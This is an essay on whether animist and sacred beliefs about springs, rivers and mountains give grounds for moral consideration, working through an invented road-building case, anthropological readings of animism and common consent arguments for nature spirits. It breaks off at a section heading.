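# Spiritual and Cultural Beliefs as Grounds for Moral Consideration

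## The question and the terms it needs

Communities in many parts of the world hold that a particular river, mountain, tree or animal is alive, sacred or a relative of theirs. The Zuni, a Pueblo people of New Mexico, regard Mount Taylor as kin. In their understanding, as The New Republic (2016) described it, water is the mountain's blood, the buried minerals are its meat, and a heart beats deep below. Scientists have found no support for some of these beliefs and have no way to test others. Either way, we can ask whether such a belief gives anyone a reason to treat the mountain as something that matters morally, and whether even people who think the belief false have that reason.

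In an invented case, villagers believe that a living being dwells in their spring. A road authority wants to build over it because that route would shorten the drive to the nearest hospital by half an hour. Its engineers have found only groundwater leaving limestone at a steady rate, and they would reconsider if their instruments recorded something that hydrology could not explain. The villagers answer that the being does not reveal itself to instruments, and that a steady flow is what one should expect while it is at peace. A normal reading therefore changes neither side's view. An abnormal one probably wouldn't settle the dispute either, since the villagers would see anger in it and the engineers would look for a blocked channel, but the authority still has to choose a route.

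### Standing, consideration and duty

Giving a thing moral consideration means giving it weight when deciding what to do, whether for its own sake or for someone else's. Moral standing is narrower, because a thing has it only if others owe it some consideration for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, which mostly calls this property "moral status", gives the example of an animal, which has status if there is some reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, whatever the effect on anyone else. A fingernail has none, and nobody needs to justify cutting one off and throwing it away. The same entry notes that the question also arises for trees, species, ecosystems and mountains, so it makes sense to ask it about a spring.

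These two ideas correspond to two kinds of duty. People owe a direct duty to the thing itself. An indirect duty concerns the thing, but people owe it to someone else. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) gives everyday examples of indirect duties. People ought not to burn down houses, smudge paintings or rip the heads off teddy bears, but someone who damages a teddy bear does not wrong the bear. Kant thought duties concerning animals were also indirect, and he objected to cruelty to animals because it might form habits that lead people to mistreat one another. *Animals and Ethics*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on indirect theories generally, animals warrant concern only if they are suitably related to human beings.

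The difference matters to the road authority because whoever holds a claim can usually waive it. If the engineers owe a duty only to the villagers, the villagers can settle, perhaps by accepting the road in return for a new well and a say in the route. If the engineers also owe a duty to something in the water, a settlement with the villagers does not release them from it, just as a parent's signature does not permit anyone to harm a child.

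People have long disagreed about what a thing must be like to have standing. One common answer is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A related answer appeals to interests. *Moral Status*, a text from Cambridge University Press, argues that only beings for whom matters can go well or badly have status, which is why paintings and cars lack it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, report that many of their colleagues take some kind of consciousness to be sufficient for moral status, while others think it is necessary and others think it is neither. Some religious traditions have never required the capacity to feel. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* (2026) notes that the Jain principle of ahimsa, or non-violence, covers all living beings, whether or not they are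 sentient. An engineer who argues that the spring has no standing because it cannot feel is therefore also assuming that only things that feel have standing, which is an ethical claim that hydrology cannot settle.

### Alive, sacred, ancestor

Animism is the view that some natural things, such as particular rivers, rocks or trees, are persons or have an inner life, though scholars disagree about whether animists need to ascribe inner states to anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animism*, an animist need not think that every rock has an inner life, only that certain rocks do, perhaps one with an odd shape or one that moves unpredictably. So the villagers can hold their view of this spring and still regard the next one down the hill as nothing more than water.

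People may say that something is alive, that it is sacred and that it is their ancestor. These are different claims, and each could be true without the others.

"It is alive" describes what the spring is like. The claim is false in the biological sense. The Prindle Institute, discussing legal rights for nature, observes that rivers and mountains are not alive, and adds that on the environmental ethicist Ronald Sandler's account, a thing has a good of its own only if it is directed at goals and this is not an accident. But the villagers probably mean that somebody is there, not that the water metabolises. Whether somebody is there does not depend on who is looking. Even if somebody is, that does not establish sentience, since a being might perceive and intend things without anything feeling good or bad to it. *The Rights of the River* reports that New Zealand announced the status of "living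 entity" for the Whanganui River in 2017, but the word "living" in a statute does not settle the matter either.

"It is sacred" is a claim about how people should treat the spring. A sacred thing is set apart for reverence, and people may not use it as an ordinary resource. It need not have a mind. A grave or a scroll can be sacred to people who would be puzzled if asked what it feels.

"It is our ancestor" describes a relation between the spring and only some people. A family across the valley can accept that the spring is the villagers' ancestor without believing it is their own. Since most ancestors are dead, the spring need not be alive now for the claim to be true. The claim also faces different objections. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the seventeenth-century Japanese writer Fukansai Habian argued that the Japanese could not descend from the Sun because humans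 beget humans and dogs beget dogs. This is a fair objection to a claim of biological descent, but not to calling a spring "grandfather" to mark its authority in village life. It also would not show that the Sun lacks a mind.

### Three meanings of "no scientific consensus"

The road authority might write in its files that there is no scientific consensus that the spring is sentient. That would be true, but people use "no scientific consensus" to describe at least three different situations, and the sensible response differs in each.

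Sometimes there is evidence but experts disagree about it, and insects are the clearest current case. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which bumblebees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar water were quicker to approach an ambiguous coloured target, much as a person in a good mood might be. Other bees rolled small balls about for long periods without any reward. The review argues that it is increasingly probable, though not certain, that insects have some form of experience. It also reports evidence that complicates this view. Repeated inescapable shocks can make an animal stop trying to escape, which looks like hopelessness, but experimenters have produced the same state in cockroaches without heads.

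Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, looked for lasting sensitivity after injury in black garden ants. They removed the end of one leg from some ants, burned it in others, and later warmed the ants on a hot plate. Four days after the injury, the amputated ants sped up at 36 °C, while unharmed ants did so at 38 °C. Contrary to the hypothesis, the burned ants did not speed up until 40 °C. However, both injured groups began to spend more time moving at lower temperatures than the unharmed ants did. The researchers say that work of this kind does not prove pain.

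Researchers disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, surveyed 100 people who study animal behaviour and found that 51% ascribed consciousness, and 67% emotions, to at least some insects. Their confidence about insect emotions averaged only 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the respondents chose to take part and the survey defined consciousness as self-awareness, which requires more than feeling. In April 2024 a group of biologists and philosophers stated in the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in insects (Quanta Magazine, *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare*, 2024). Hakwan Lau objected, in The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness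 hinder progress*, that overstating the evidence could hold back the search for better tests. Basile and Brown argue in *Declaring Animal Consciousness Does Not Benefit Comparative Cognition* that such declarations "grossly overstate our meager evidence" and that the case for animal welfare does not need them.

In a dispute like this, the next experiment could change people's minds. It makes sense to estimate how likely it is that insects feel, keep studying them and take some care in the meantime. The Declaration's signatories go further and hold that ignoring a realistic possibility is irresponsible, as quoted in Scientific American. Demanding proof first would be a mistake, because nobody has it for any animal. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* makes this point about crustaceans, in reply to critics who accuse researchers of claiming to have proved pain. Those researchers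 had said outright that proof was impossible.

Investigation gives no support to the claim that a river has feelings, at least on mainstream accounts of sentience, which look for nervous systems, behaviour that weighs one risk against another, or certain kinds of information processing. The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses the term "sentience candidate" for a system with an evidence-based, realistic possibility of sentience and enough evidence to design precautions. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, he counts all adult insects as candidates, but he calls the sentience of plants speculative and does not even list them as priorities for investigation. There is less evidence of sentience in a river than in a plant. Habian similarly argued that if the moon were animate, it would zigzag like an ant, and that its path is far too regular for that. His test was crude, since a mind might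 prefer straight lines, but he saw that a claim about a mind can have observable consequences.

The absence of the expected signs counts against the claim but does not refute it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong stress that nobody knows how to test for consciousness in general, and panpsychists hold that mind is present throughout nature. But if everything is conscious, so is the tarmac, and consciousness gives the engineers no reason to take more care with this spring than with the road. The reasonable response is to give the river's supposed feelings little or no weight until new evidence appears, and to ask whether there are other reasons to protect it.

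The villagers' claim is different again, because they have framed it so that any observation, whether of a steady flow or a failing one, is consistent with it. Some animist claims can't be tested for another reason. On the anthropologist Tim Ingold's reading, they are not hypotheses, and an animist who calls whales persons is showing a knowledge of how to get along with whales rather than proposing a theory about them. In either case, paying for a longer survey would not help. The engineers can't say that science has disproved the being, but this doesn't support the villagers' claim, since science also can't rule out a second being in the hillside that longs for the road. Any reason to favour one being over the other would have to come from something other than measurement.

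Precaution is also hard to apply here. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong remark that an omnipotent God would not be a sentience candidate in Birch's sense, since people have little idea what could threaten God's welfare. The same is true of the being in the spring. A culvert might hurt it, or it might move upstream, and only the villagers claim to know which.

A claim can also change category. If the villagers add that the spring will run dry within a year of the first digging, they have made a prediction that the engineers can check.

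### Four routes from belief to consideration

The villagers' belief could give the engineers a reason in four ways, and people arguing about sacred places often switch between them without noticing.

The belief might be evidence of a mind. The villagers have lived beside the spring for generations, and peoples who never met them have reached similar judgements about other waters. If such judgements tend to be right, an outsider who learns of them should think it more likely that a being with a mind is present at the spring. If that being is sentient, the engineers would probably owe it a direct duty. How much the belief counts as evidence depends on how people came to hold it.

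The villagers' claim that the spring is sacred might instead be testimony about value. A trained musician can tell a novice that a piece is good before the novice can hear why. The villagers may likewise have learned to see a worth in the spring that a newcomer misses. That worth need not involve a mind. The engineers would then have to judge whether the villagers are well placed to recognise this kind of value.

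On a third view, the belief is part of a relationship that gives the spring its standing, not a report of something hidden. Philosophers call this type of theory a relational account because it makes standing depend on actual or possible relationships, and not only on a thing's own properties. On this view, the spring matters as kin because the villagers live with it that way, greeting it, bringing it the first fruits and naming their children after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two reasons for a parent not to kill their child, one that comes from being the parent and one that any stranger shares. Anyone defending a relational account of the spring has to say which sort of reason the relationship gives people, and whether the engineers have it too.

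The remaining argument is based on the respect the engineers owe the villagers. Because the spring matters to the villagers, the engineers should give it weight in their plans. This duty is indirect because it depends on the villagers' reverence for the spring rather than on the spring's own nature.

Someone can therefore reject the claim about a mind and still accept a duty of respect. The chief engineer could be certain that there is nobody in the water and still think that pouring concrete over the centre of the villagers' religious life, without asking them, would wrong them. These opinions do not conflict, because one is about the spring and the other is about the villagers. Arguments over the moral status of infants have the same structure. A philosopher who holds that infants lack the capacities on which full moral status depends can still find very strong reasons not to kill them,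 because of what it would do to their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those reasons are not for the infants' own sake.

The routes differ most clearly once the last villager has gone and nobody anywhere reveres the spring. Little then remains of the duty of respect beyond whatever the living owe to the dead. Kinship no longer gives a reason for moral consideration either, unless a possible relationship is enough. But any being in the water would still be there, as would any value the villagers had correctly seen.

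## What people claim when they call a river or mountain alive or sacred

The engineers need to understand what the villagers mean before they can learn anything about the spring from the villagers' belief. An interpreter might translate three different remarks as "the spring is alive": that a being lives in the water, that the water is itself a being, or that the village treats the water much as it treats a neighbour. Anthropologists have argued since the nineteenth century about what animists mean. Five interpretations account for most of the debate, and they differ on whether animists are stating a fact at all.

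### Spirits, inner lives and points of view

Edward Tylor, the Victorian who introduced the study of animism to anthropology, thought that animists were making a false factual claim. His theory, as De Smedt and De Cruz summarise it in *Animisms* (2023), starts with people wondering how a living body differs from a corpse. They conclude that everyone has a second, spiritual body, which roams at night in dreams and leaves for good at death. Tylor collected accounts of dreams, including those of Zulu sleepers whom an ancestor's shade visited with a warning (Swancutt, *Animism*, Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, 2019). People also dream of animals, plants and objects, so Tylor thought they came to believe that these had souls too.

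For Tylor, a villager who calls the spring alive is claiming that a spirit lives in it. The spirit is separate from the water and could leave while the spring kept flowing. Durrant and Dickinson (2021), in *Editorial*, object that speaking of people "imputing" spirit to a lake already suggests that no spirit is there. They are right about the tone, and the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie still treats animism as misperception. But an outsider can state the claim in Tylor's terms without sharing his view that it is false.

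The French anthropologist Philippe Descola describes animism without assuming that a separate spirit lives inside the tree or spring. He compares outlooks by how they treat interiority, a being's self-aware inner life, and physicality, what its body equips it to do. Naturalism, his term for the modern Western outlook, holds that beings are made of similar stuff but differ in their inner lives. Animism holds the reverse, that beings have the same kind of inner life but different bodies. A tree cannot walk, and its inner life will be unlike a raven's, but it has one. Descola worked among the Achuar of Ecuador, and Stringer (2025), in *Grammatical Reflections of Sentient Landscapes*, repeats his report that Achuar hunters count toucans and howler monkeys as brothers-in-law. On this reading, villagers who call a spring alive are claiming that the spring itself has a mind, which is also a factual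 claim.

The Yup'ik of the Bering Sea coast come close to calling the ocean alive, because they make definite claims about what it perceives and dislikes. According to Swancutt, they hold that it has eyes, sees everything and dislikes people visiting the waterfront after a birth or a death. In early spring, when grebes foul the water and the blood of seals spreads through it, the eyes go blind and hunters can approach safely.

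Other people call things alive without meaning that they are persons. Vasili Shalugin, an elderly hunter of the Siberian Yukaghir, told the anthropologist Rane Willerslev that animals, trees and rivers are "people like us" because they move, grow and breathe. He said that stones, skis and food are alive too, but they cannot move and are not people. Some Yukaghir explain the difference by saying that a stone has one soul, whereas a river has further souls that let it move, grow and breathe.

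The Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro found a stranger claim among some Indigenous peoples of the Americas, that animals see themselves as humans and live as humans do. He calls this perspectivism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his examples of a jaguar that sees the blood it laps as beer and a vulture that sees maggots as grilled fish. Perspectivism depends on a factual claim, that things look a certain way to the jaguar, so it differs from the view that everyone has their own truth. It helps less with springs, because Viveiros de Castro drew it from a limited number of cultures and its standard cases are animals. A belief about jaguars is no evidence about a river unless the people who hold it also think the river has a point of view.

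### Skill and social dealings

Tim Ingold calls animism "a condition of being alive to the world", by which he means a trained readiness to notice and respond. His animist knows how to get along with whales but has no theory about them. Someone with this skill need not be asserting anything, but the skill can still be informative. A ferryman who has read a river for forty years knows things about its currents that a surveyor does not. His success shows that the river follows regular patterns, but leaves open whether it has feelings.

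Ingold also holds, as a philosophical thesis, that animacy comes before any division between spirit and matter, so people never start with lifeless matter and project life onto it. De Smedt and De Cruz draw on this to argue that treating lifelessness as the default is an assumption that needs defending. They may be right, but the thesis, like panpsychism, applies to the road as well as the spring, so it does not distinguish between them.

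On the social reading, a thing becomes a person through people's dealings with it. Nurit Bird-David, who worked among the Nayaka of India, argues that a tree becomes a person for animists as, and because, they socialise with it. They do not first decide that it is a person and then start talking to it. Harvey (2017), in *If Not all Stones Are Alive…*, develops a similar view from the work of the American anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell, who coined the phrase "other-than-human persons". For Harvey, being a person means acting as one towards others, under local rules about courtesy, gifts and obligations.

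On a strict version of this reading, the villagers are asserting a fact about themselves and the spring: they greet it, bring it things and expect something back. Anyone could observe the greetings and gifts, but the expectation is harder to interpret. Harvey describes persons as wilfully responsive and communicative, and he quotes Hallowell's remark that the Ojibwe act as if they were dealing with persons who understand speech and have a will. If the villagers think the spring understands them, they are making a claim about a mind after all. If they don't, their greeting might be closer to a sailor's fondness for a ship. The social reading explains well how people come to make such attributions, but it is much less clear about what they then believe.

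### Some stones but not others

Hallowell's fieldwork is the best-known test of these readings. He worked in the 1930s among the Ojibwe of the Berens River in Canada (*A. Irving Hallowell’s research on the Ojibwe animism*). The Ojibwe word for stone is grammatically "animate," so he asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long while and answered, "No! But some are."

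According to Hallowell (1960), in *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View*, Ojibwe claims that particular stones are alive came from experience. One man told him that during a ceremony of the Midewiwin, a religious society that the man's father led, he and others had watched a big round stone roll around the tent after his father. Hallowell's friend Chief Berens owned a boulder with contours like eyes and a mouth. When Berens's great-grandfather tapped it with a new knife, the mouth would open and he would take out a small sack of medicine. By Hallowell's time the boulder no longer did this. Hallowell concluded that the Ojibwe see stones in general as no more animate than anyone else does. They have no doctrine about stones, but they leave open the possibility that a particular stone is alive, which Europeans rule out beforehand.

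These stories count against treating Ojibwe animism as only attentiveness or good manners, since people cited what they had seen as evidence that a stone had moved. But even the old man did not take what he saw as evidence of a mind in the stone, because the Ojibwe attributed the rolling to the ceremonial leader's power and not to the stone's own will. Only one of Hallowell's stories includes a stone that is said to answer a question. A white trader dug up a boulder in his potato patch and suggested to John Duck, who led another ceremony, that it must belong to Duck's pavilion. Duck bent down, asked the stone in a low voice whether it had ever been there, and reported that it said no. Even here Hallowell says only that Duck treated the stone as if it were a person. So "some stones are alive" could mean that some stones move under a powerful man's influence, or that some can answer a question,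 and only the second meaning ascribes a mind to them.

In Australia the dispute is about land. Mathews (2004), in *Land Metaphysics*, reports anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose's view that "country", in the Aboriginal English sense of land to which a people belongs, sees, hears, smells, feels and speaks. Peterson (2011), in *Is the Aboriginal Landscape Sentient?*, notes that anthropologists often call the landscape "sentient" for Aboriginal people without making clear whether they mean it metaphorically. He examines the evidence on whether the Warlpiri, a desert people of central Australia, are animists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his discussion in noting that some supposedly animist communities have social relations with non-human persons but do not seem to believe that these persons are sentient or have souls or inner states.

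Peterson's later article *Place, Personhood and Marginalization* (2015) describes a cosmology in which ancestral beings came up from under the ground, lived on the surface, and became hills and waterholes or left them behind as traces. Then they sank back, exhausted. Each feature contains something of the ancestor, and at certain places the life force is so abundant that it can enter a woman and make her pregnant. These are factual claims about where a hill came from and what power it holds, not about whether it feels anything.

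The Warlpiri do seem to think that some beings in the landscape can act. Vaarzon-Morel (2016), in *Continuity and Change in Warlpiri Practices of Marking the Landscape*, found that people driving through strangers' country generally keep close to the road because spirits at dangerous places might make them ill. Merlan, in *Ghost twitter in Indigenous Australia*, separates sentience from agency for this sort of reason, and she complains that the Australian public notices the world-founding ancestors at the expense of the many other beings that Aboriginal people describe. She also doubts that Indigenous and non-Indigenous experiences of a sentient environment can be compared on common terms. If she is right, "sentient" is at best a rough translation, and its use does not by itself support a claim about pleasure and pain.

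### What grammar can show

Stringer hopes that language can settle some of these questions. He argues that outsiders often suspect Indigenous claimants of inventing a religion to suit a lawsuit, and that because grammar changes slowly, it can show that the belief is old. In northern Peru, Spanish speakers who propose going to see an *apu*, an ancestor mountain, put the word *a* before its name, as Spanish speakers normally do when a direct object is a person. In Navajo, word order depends on a ranking that puts humans above bears, bears above cats, and wind above trees. The botanist Robin Wall Kimmerer, a member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, makes a related case in *Braiding Sweetgrass* (2013). Potawatomi, which is close to Ojibwe, has a verb meaning "to be a bay", and its speakers use animate forms for rocks, water and fire as well as for animals. Kimmerer calls this a "grammar of animacy"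 and argues that calling all of these "it" in English encourages people to treat them as things to use.

Hallowell's evidence is a reason to be cautious about inferring beliefs from noun classes. The Ojibwe animate class includes kettles, pipes, thunder, the sun, and some trees but not others. Hallowell adds that no speaker he knew was consciously aware of the distinction, and the old man who used animate forms for every stone thought that only some were alive. The linguist Joseph Greenberg argued that the class is only a fact about the language unless speakers behave in some common way towards everything in it. English speakers similarly say that the sun rises, whatever they believe about the solar system.

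Grammar is better evidence where speakers have a choice. If Peruvians use the personal *a* before one mountain but not before an ordinary hill, they are marking a difference they see between the two. Stringer's Māori example is meant to show a similar distinction, since he reports that people ask "who" a mountain is but "what" a meal is. The example is weakened by the question word he prints for the mountain, *hea*, which ordinarily asks about a place. The usual word for "who" is *wai*. The Māori and Peruvian examples also both rest on personal communications to him, not on a survey of how people talk.

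Vocabulary can mislead in the same way. Peterson cites Fred Myers's finding that the Pintupi, western neighbours of the Warlpiri, use a single word, *walytja*, for their relatives, their possessions and themselves. A Pintupi speaker who calls a place *walytja* is saying that speaker and place belong together, but not that the place has a mind, since the word also applies to possessions. At most, grammar and vocabulary show that a community has long made a certain distinction, not why it did so or whether the distinction matches anything in the world.

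### Belief and credence

People can also hold the same claim in different ways. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues in *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014) that English uses "belief" for two attitudes. A factual belief, such as that the stove is hot, guides a person in every setting, informs the rest of their reasoning and gives way to contrary evidence whether they like it or not. A religious credence (here, not a degree of probability) guides people mainly in certain settings, such as a ceremony or a holy day. It doesn't inform much of their other reasoning, and they can keep it despite evidence against it.

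The distinction matters to the road authority. If the villagers formed their conviction by observing the spring, and would drop it if they observed something different, it might be evidence about the spring. If it is a credence, the authority can learn a lot from it about what the villagers value and how they see themselves, but very little about the spring.

Some of the ethnography fits Van Leeuwen's pattern. De Smedt and De Cruz report that the Yup'ik invite animals to their ceremonies as persons, but outside the ceremonies they treat a bear with caution rather than courtesy. De Smedt and De Cruz conclude from this that the Yup'ik are not confused about bears, which seems right. The Yup'ik attitude also seems to depend on the setting, although people can consider someone a person and still keep well away from him.

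Critics reply that the distinction misdescribes many believers. Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne argued in 2016 that many religious people hold their doctrines as plain fact, and parents who refuse medicine for a sick child because they trust in prayer are hard to describe otherwise. Neil Levy added in 2017 that ordinary factual beliefs depend on setting too. Warlpiri drivers who keep to the road for fear of illness are acting on their belief outside any ceremony. Swancutt describes young Christians among the Bidayuh of Malaysian Borneo who wanted to leave their parents' spirits behind and chose to forget the rules for dealing with them, or never to learn them. People there considered the spirits more forgiving of ignorance than of carelessness. Someone who still plans around a spirit's temper after giving up its rites seems to believe in it much as people believe in ordinary things.

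Van Leeuwen's distinction is more useful for asking what particular people believe than as a general theory of religion. The engineers could find out whether villagers avoid the spring at night when nobody is watching, or whether a farmer has ever given up a good well site for fear of disturbing it. Accepting such inconvenience or loss outside the ceremonies would suggest factual belief, though it wouldn't show whether the belief was true.

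### Persons whom people kill, and relics that feel nothing

People can call a spring a person without wanting it left alone. Hallowell's 1926 study described peoples around the Arctic who hunt bears but address them as kin. When they speak to a bear, both before and after its death, they avoid the ordinary word for "bear" and use a kinship term such as "grandfather" instead.

The Eveny of Siberia regard the spirits of game animals as parents to all humans. Swancutt writes that a hunter brings a child on the child's first hunt so that the animal will pity the child and come within range. After the kill, the hunter tells the animal's spirit that it came willingly and begs it not to harm them. The Rarámuri of Mexico also count the creatures they hunt and eat as kin. The Ojibwe regard a *windigo* (a man-eating giant, or a human turning into one) as a person whom others must kill, even if he is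 a close relative.

In these communities, personhood brings obligations about how to behave, but not immunity from harm. Hunters should ask, thank, apologise and perhaps take no more than they need. The villagers could therefore call their spring a person and still agree to the road, provided somebody asked the spring in the proper form, or they could refuse. Because calling the spring a person doesn't determine which they would choose, the engineers will have to ask them.

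People can revere a sacred thing without believing that it has a mind, as Christians do when they venerate a saint's bone. Thomas Aquinas held that they honour the lifeless body for the sake of the soul once united with it, much as children treasure their dead father's ring or coat, a comparison he took from Augustine. Any duty to care for the bone is then indirect, owed to the saint or to God. People might likewise revere a spring because of someone who once drank there. The Warlpiri case lies somewhere in between. Vaarzon-Morel explains that places are sacred because they embody ancestral persons or their substances, so people revere them partly for the ancestor's sake, but something of the ancestor is still there.

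The five readings therefore give the same sentence different evidential uses:

| Reading | What "the spring is alive" asserts | What the belief could be evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Tylor: indwelling spirits | A spirit lives in the water and could leave it | A mind at the spring, separate from the water |
| Descola: shared interiority | The spring itself has an inner life | A mind belonging to the spring; sentience only if that inner life includes good or bad feelings |
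| Viveiros de Castro: perspectivism | The spring has a point of view and sees itself as a person | A point of view, but only where the people concerned extend the idea from animals to springs |
| Ingold: attentive practice | No separate fact; the speaker knows how to respond to the spring | How the spring behaves, including patterns that newcomers miss |
| Hallowell, Bird-David and Harvey: social dealings | The village and the spring have dealings that carry obligations | A relationship; a mind only where people also report that the spring understands or answers |

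## Agreement among isolated societies as evidence for spirits

If the villagers are making a claim about a mind, the engineers cannot measure whether it is true, but they can notice that peoples all over the world have made similar claims about other waters. Common consent arguments treat a belief as probably true because very many people, or many independent groups, hold it. Philosophers have mostly used such arguments to defend belief in God. In 2020 Tiddy Smith, a philosopher at Otago University who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animism, used one to defend belief in nature spirits.

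### The argument for nature spirits

The older argument concludes that God exists because nearly everyone in nearly every nation has believed in a god. *How to Debunk Animism* (Hendricks 2021) reports that Smith rejected both of the argument's premises. Whole populations have been wrong together, so agreement alone does not guarantee truth. Many religions also have no creator or supreme god, so agreement was never universal. *Counting hiddenness* (Green 2023) reports that most anthropologists think belief in many gods has been more common, across cultures and times, than belief in one.

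Smith's own version asks who reached the belief without help:

1. In nearly every isolated community and nearly every period of history, almost everyone has believed that some rocks, rivers, mountains and trees have spirits that make things happen, and these communities reached the belief independently.
2. When almost everyone in nearly every isolated community and period believes something without having taken it from outsiders, it is probably true.
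3. So it is probable that some rocks, rivers, mountains and trees have such spirits.

The argument works only if spirits affect the world. If a spirit never affected anything, it could not have led anyone to believe in it, so people's beliefs would be no evidence of whether it existed.

The argument also depends heavily on the societies having reached their beliefs independently. Braddock (2023), in *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, imagines a class of twenty students working on a maths problem. If eighteen reach the same answer separately, the other two should become less sure of theirs, because eighteen people working alone rarely make the same mistake. If seventeen had copied from the eighteenth, their agreement would be little more evidence than one student's answer. Smith's isolated communities are like the students who worked alone, and he calls their agreement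 "nearly miraculous". But students who work alone can still make the same mistake if they use the same misprinted textbook. Isolated peoples could also share an error, because the human mind may be prone to finding other minds where there are none.

Agreement among isolated societies gives much less support to a creator God than to spirits. Braddock estimates that around 90% of people alive today believe in a High God, a supreme being who created or governs everything. Smith accepts that theism is now more popular than animism, but he attributes its success to colonisation, imported disease, economic pressure and missionaries. These would have spread the belief whether or not it was true. He argues that belief in spirits arose in places that none of these had reached.

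A person could accept all this and still believe in both God and spirits, because Smith's contrast is about how the two beliefs spread. Van Eyghen argues in *From Theism to Spirit Beliefs* that the case for God indirectly supports belief in spirits, partly because spirits are more likely to exist if there is a supernatural realm.

### What thirty-three hunter-gatherer societies show

Smith cites Peoples, Duda and Marlowe (2016), *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion*, for his claim that isolated societies converge on animism. They took 28 societies from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of cultures that anthropologists use for comparison, and added five for geographic balance. They chose the 28 partly because farming and herding each supplied less than a tenth of the food, and they left out peoples who hunted on horseback. They then used the ethnographic record to mark whether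 each society had each of seven religious traits, including animism, belief in an afterlife, shamanism and belief in a high god.

Peoples and colleagues then estimated what the ancestors of these societies had believed. They combined 301 published trees, based on genes or languages, into a single family tree of the 33 populations and worked backwards along its branches using two methods. One finds the history that needs the fewest gains and losses of a trait, and the other finds the ancestral state that would make today's pattern most probable.

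All 33 societies were animist. Only 39% had a high god, and 15% had one that took an active part in human affairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second method put support for animism in the last common ancestor of these peoples at 0.99. Support for belief in an afterlife was 0.5, which leaves that question open. These figures fit Smith's contrast between spirits and creator gods well, but they support his first premise less firmly than "33 out of 33" suggests.

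One reason is the definition of animism. Peoples and colleagues counted a society as animist if its people believe that all natural things have "intentionality (or a vital force)" and can influence human lives. Including all natural things goes further than Smith's argument requires, and further than the old Ojibwe man would have gone, since he said that only some stones were alive. Smith's argument also requires minds, and a vital force need not have one. The study marks the Warlpiri (under the older spelling "Walbiri") as animist, but a waterhole that holds an ancestor's power could satisfy this definition without having an inner life. The 33 societies may therefore agree on something vaguer than the existence of spirits.

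The coding also gives one answer for each society, so it cannot show whether almost everyone in it believed, or how firmly. In an article excerpted by e-flux, an anthropologist questions whether recent studies overstate how seriously indigenous peoples take their animist beliefs, and says he is no longer convinced that seriousness is central to animism. If some of the apparent agreement is playful or half-meant, it is weaker evidence for spirits.

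It is also unclear how isolated these societies were. Peoples and colleagues selected them by how they got their food, and a society could qualify even if it got much of its food through trade. The Sandawe of East Africa, one of the five additions, now live mainly by herding and farming. Smith's premise covers nearly every historical era, but the researchers caution that present-day hunter-gatherers are not direct analogues of early human societies.

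The most serious difficulty is that the 33 societies may have inherited animism from a common ancestor. If so, they did not reach the belief separately, and their agreement is not independent evidence for spirits. Peoples and colleagues claim common descent only for basic concepts, not for particular beliefs, but Smith's argument relies on the basic concept of animism.

Smith has a partial answer. When every society in a sample has a trait, this kind of reconstruction almost always assigns it to their common ancestor too. The researchers would still have found animism in all 33 societies if each had invented it independently, so the study can't show whether it was inherited or arose separately. Smith could add that every generation had the chance to drop the belief. High gods and ancestor worship seem to have come and gone fairly easily along the branches of the tree, while animism stayed.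 Something must have kept it in place, and Peoples and colleagues think it was the ordinary human ability to work out what others intend, which would have had this effect whether or not spirits exist.

### The silence of the spirits

Hendricks grants both of Smith's premises for the sake of argument and offers counterevidence. He adapts the philosopher John Schellenberg's argument against God. Schellenberg holds that a perfectly loving God would always be open to a relationship with anyone capable of one. Nobody can have a conscious relationship with someone they think does not exist, so such a God would not leave people in unbelief unless they were resisting a relationship with him. Some people seem to disbelieve without resisting, so Schellenberg concludes that this God does not exist.

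Nature spirits need not be loving, so Hendricks uses a weaker form of the argument, based on what we should expect to see. Smith describes nature spirits as having an inner life like ours. Hendricks reasons that if they revealed themselves to Native Americans five hundred years ago, we should expect them to reveal themselves to North Americans now, since people have not changed enough to explain why they would stop. The spirits would also have a new motive, because modern societies are destroying the places they inhabit and might stop if they knew the spirits were there. Widespread disbelief today is therefore surprising if there are spirits but not if there are none.

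As an illustration, Hendricks supposes that agreement among isolated societies makes animism three times more likely, a figure he does not derive from data. He claims that modern disbelief makes animism at least three times less likely, so anyone who considers both ends up no more confident in spirits than before. He is inclined to think modern disbelief is much stronger evidence than the agreement, but he gives no separate argument for that.

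His first reason is weak. A being can have an inner life like ours without wanting to make itself known to everyone, just as many people live for years beside neighbours who have never heard of them. The second reason is better, because almost any creature with a mind would try to avoid being destroyed. It still assumes that a spirit knows what a bulldozer is about to do and can object, but Smith cannot easily deny that spirits can make themselves known, because his own argument requires that they once did so all over the world.

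Hendricks also considers whether the spirits might have died out, and finds no reason to think so. Smith rejects the idea too, saying that it hardly helps to explain why isolated peoples agreed. Smith's objection seems wrong, since spirits that once lived and have since died would explain both why those peoples agreed and why there is no sign of spirits now. But the idea has no independent support, and it would not help the villagers, because a road cannot harm spirits that are already extinct.

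### Four assumptions and a history of coercion

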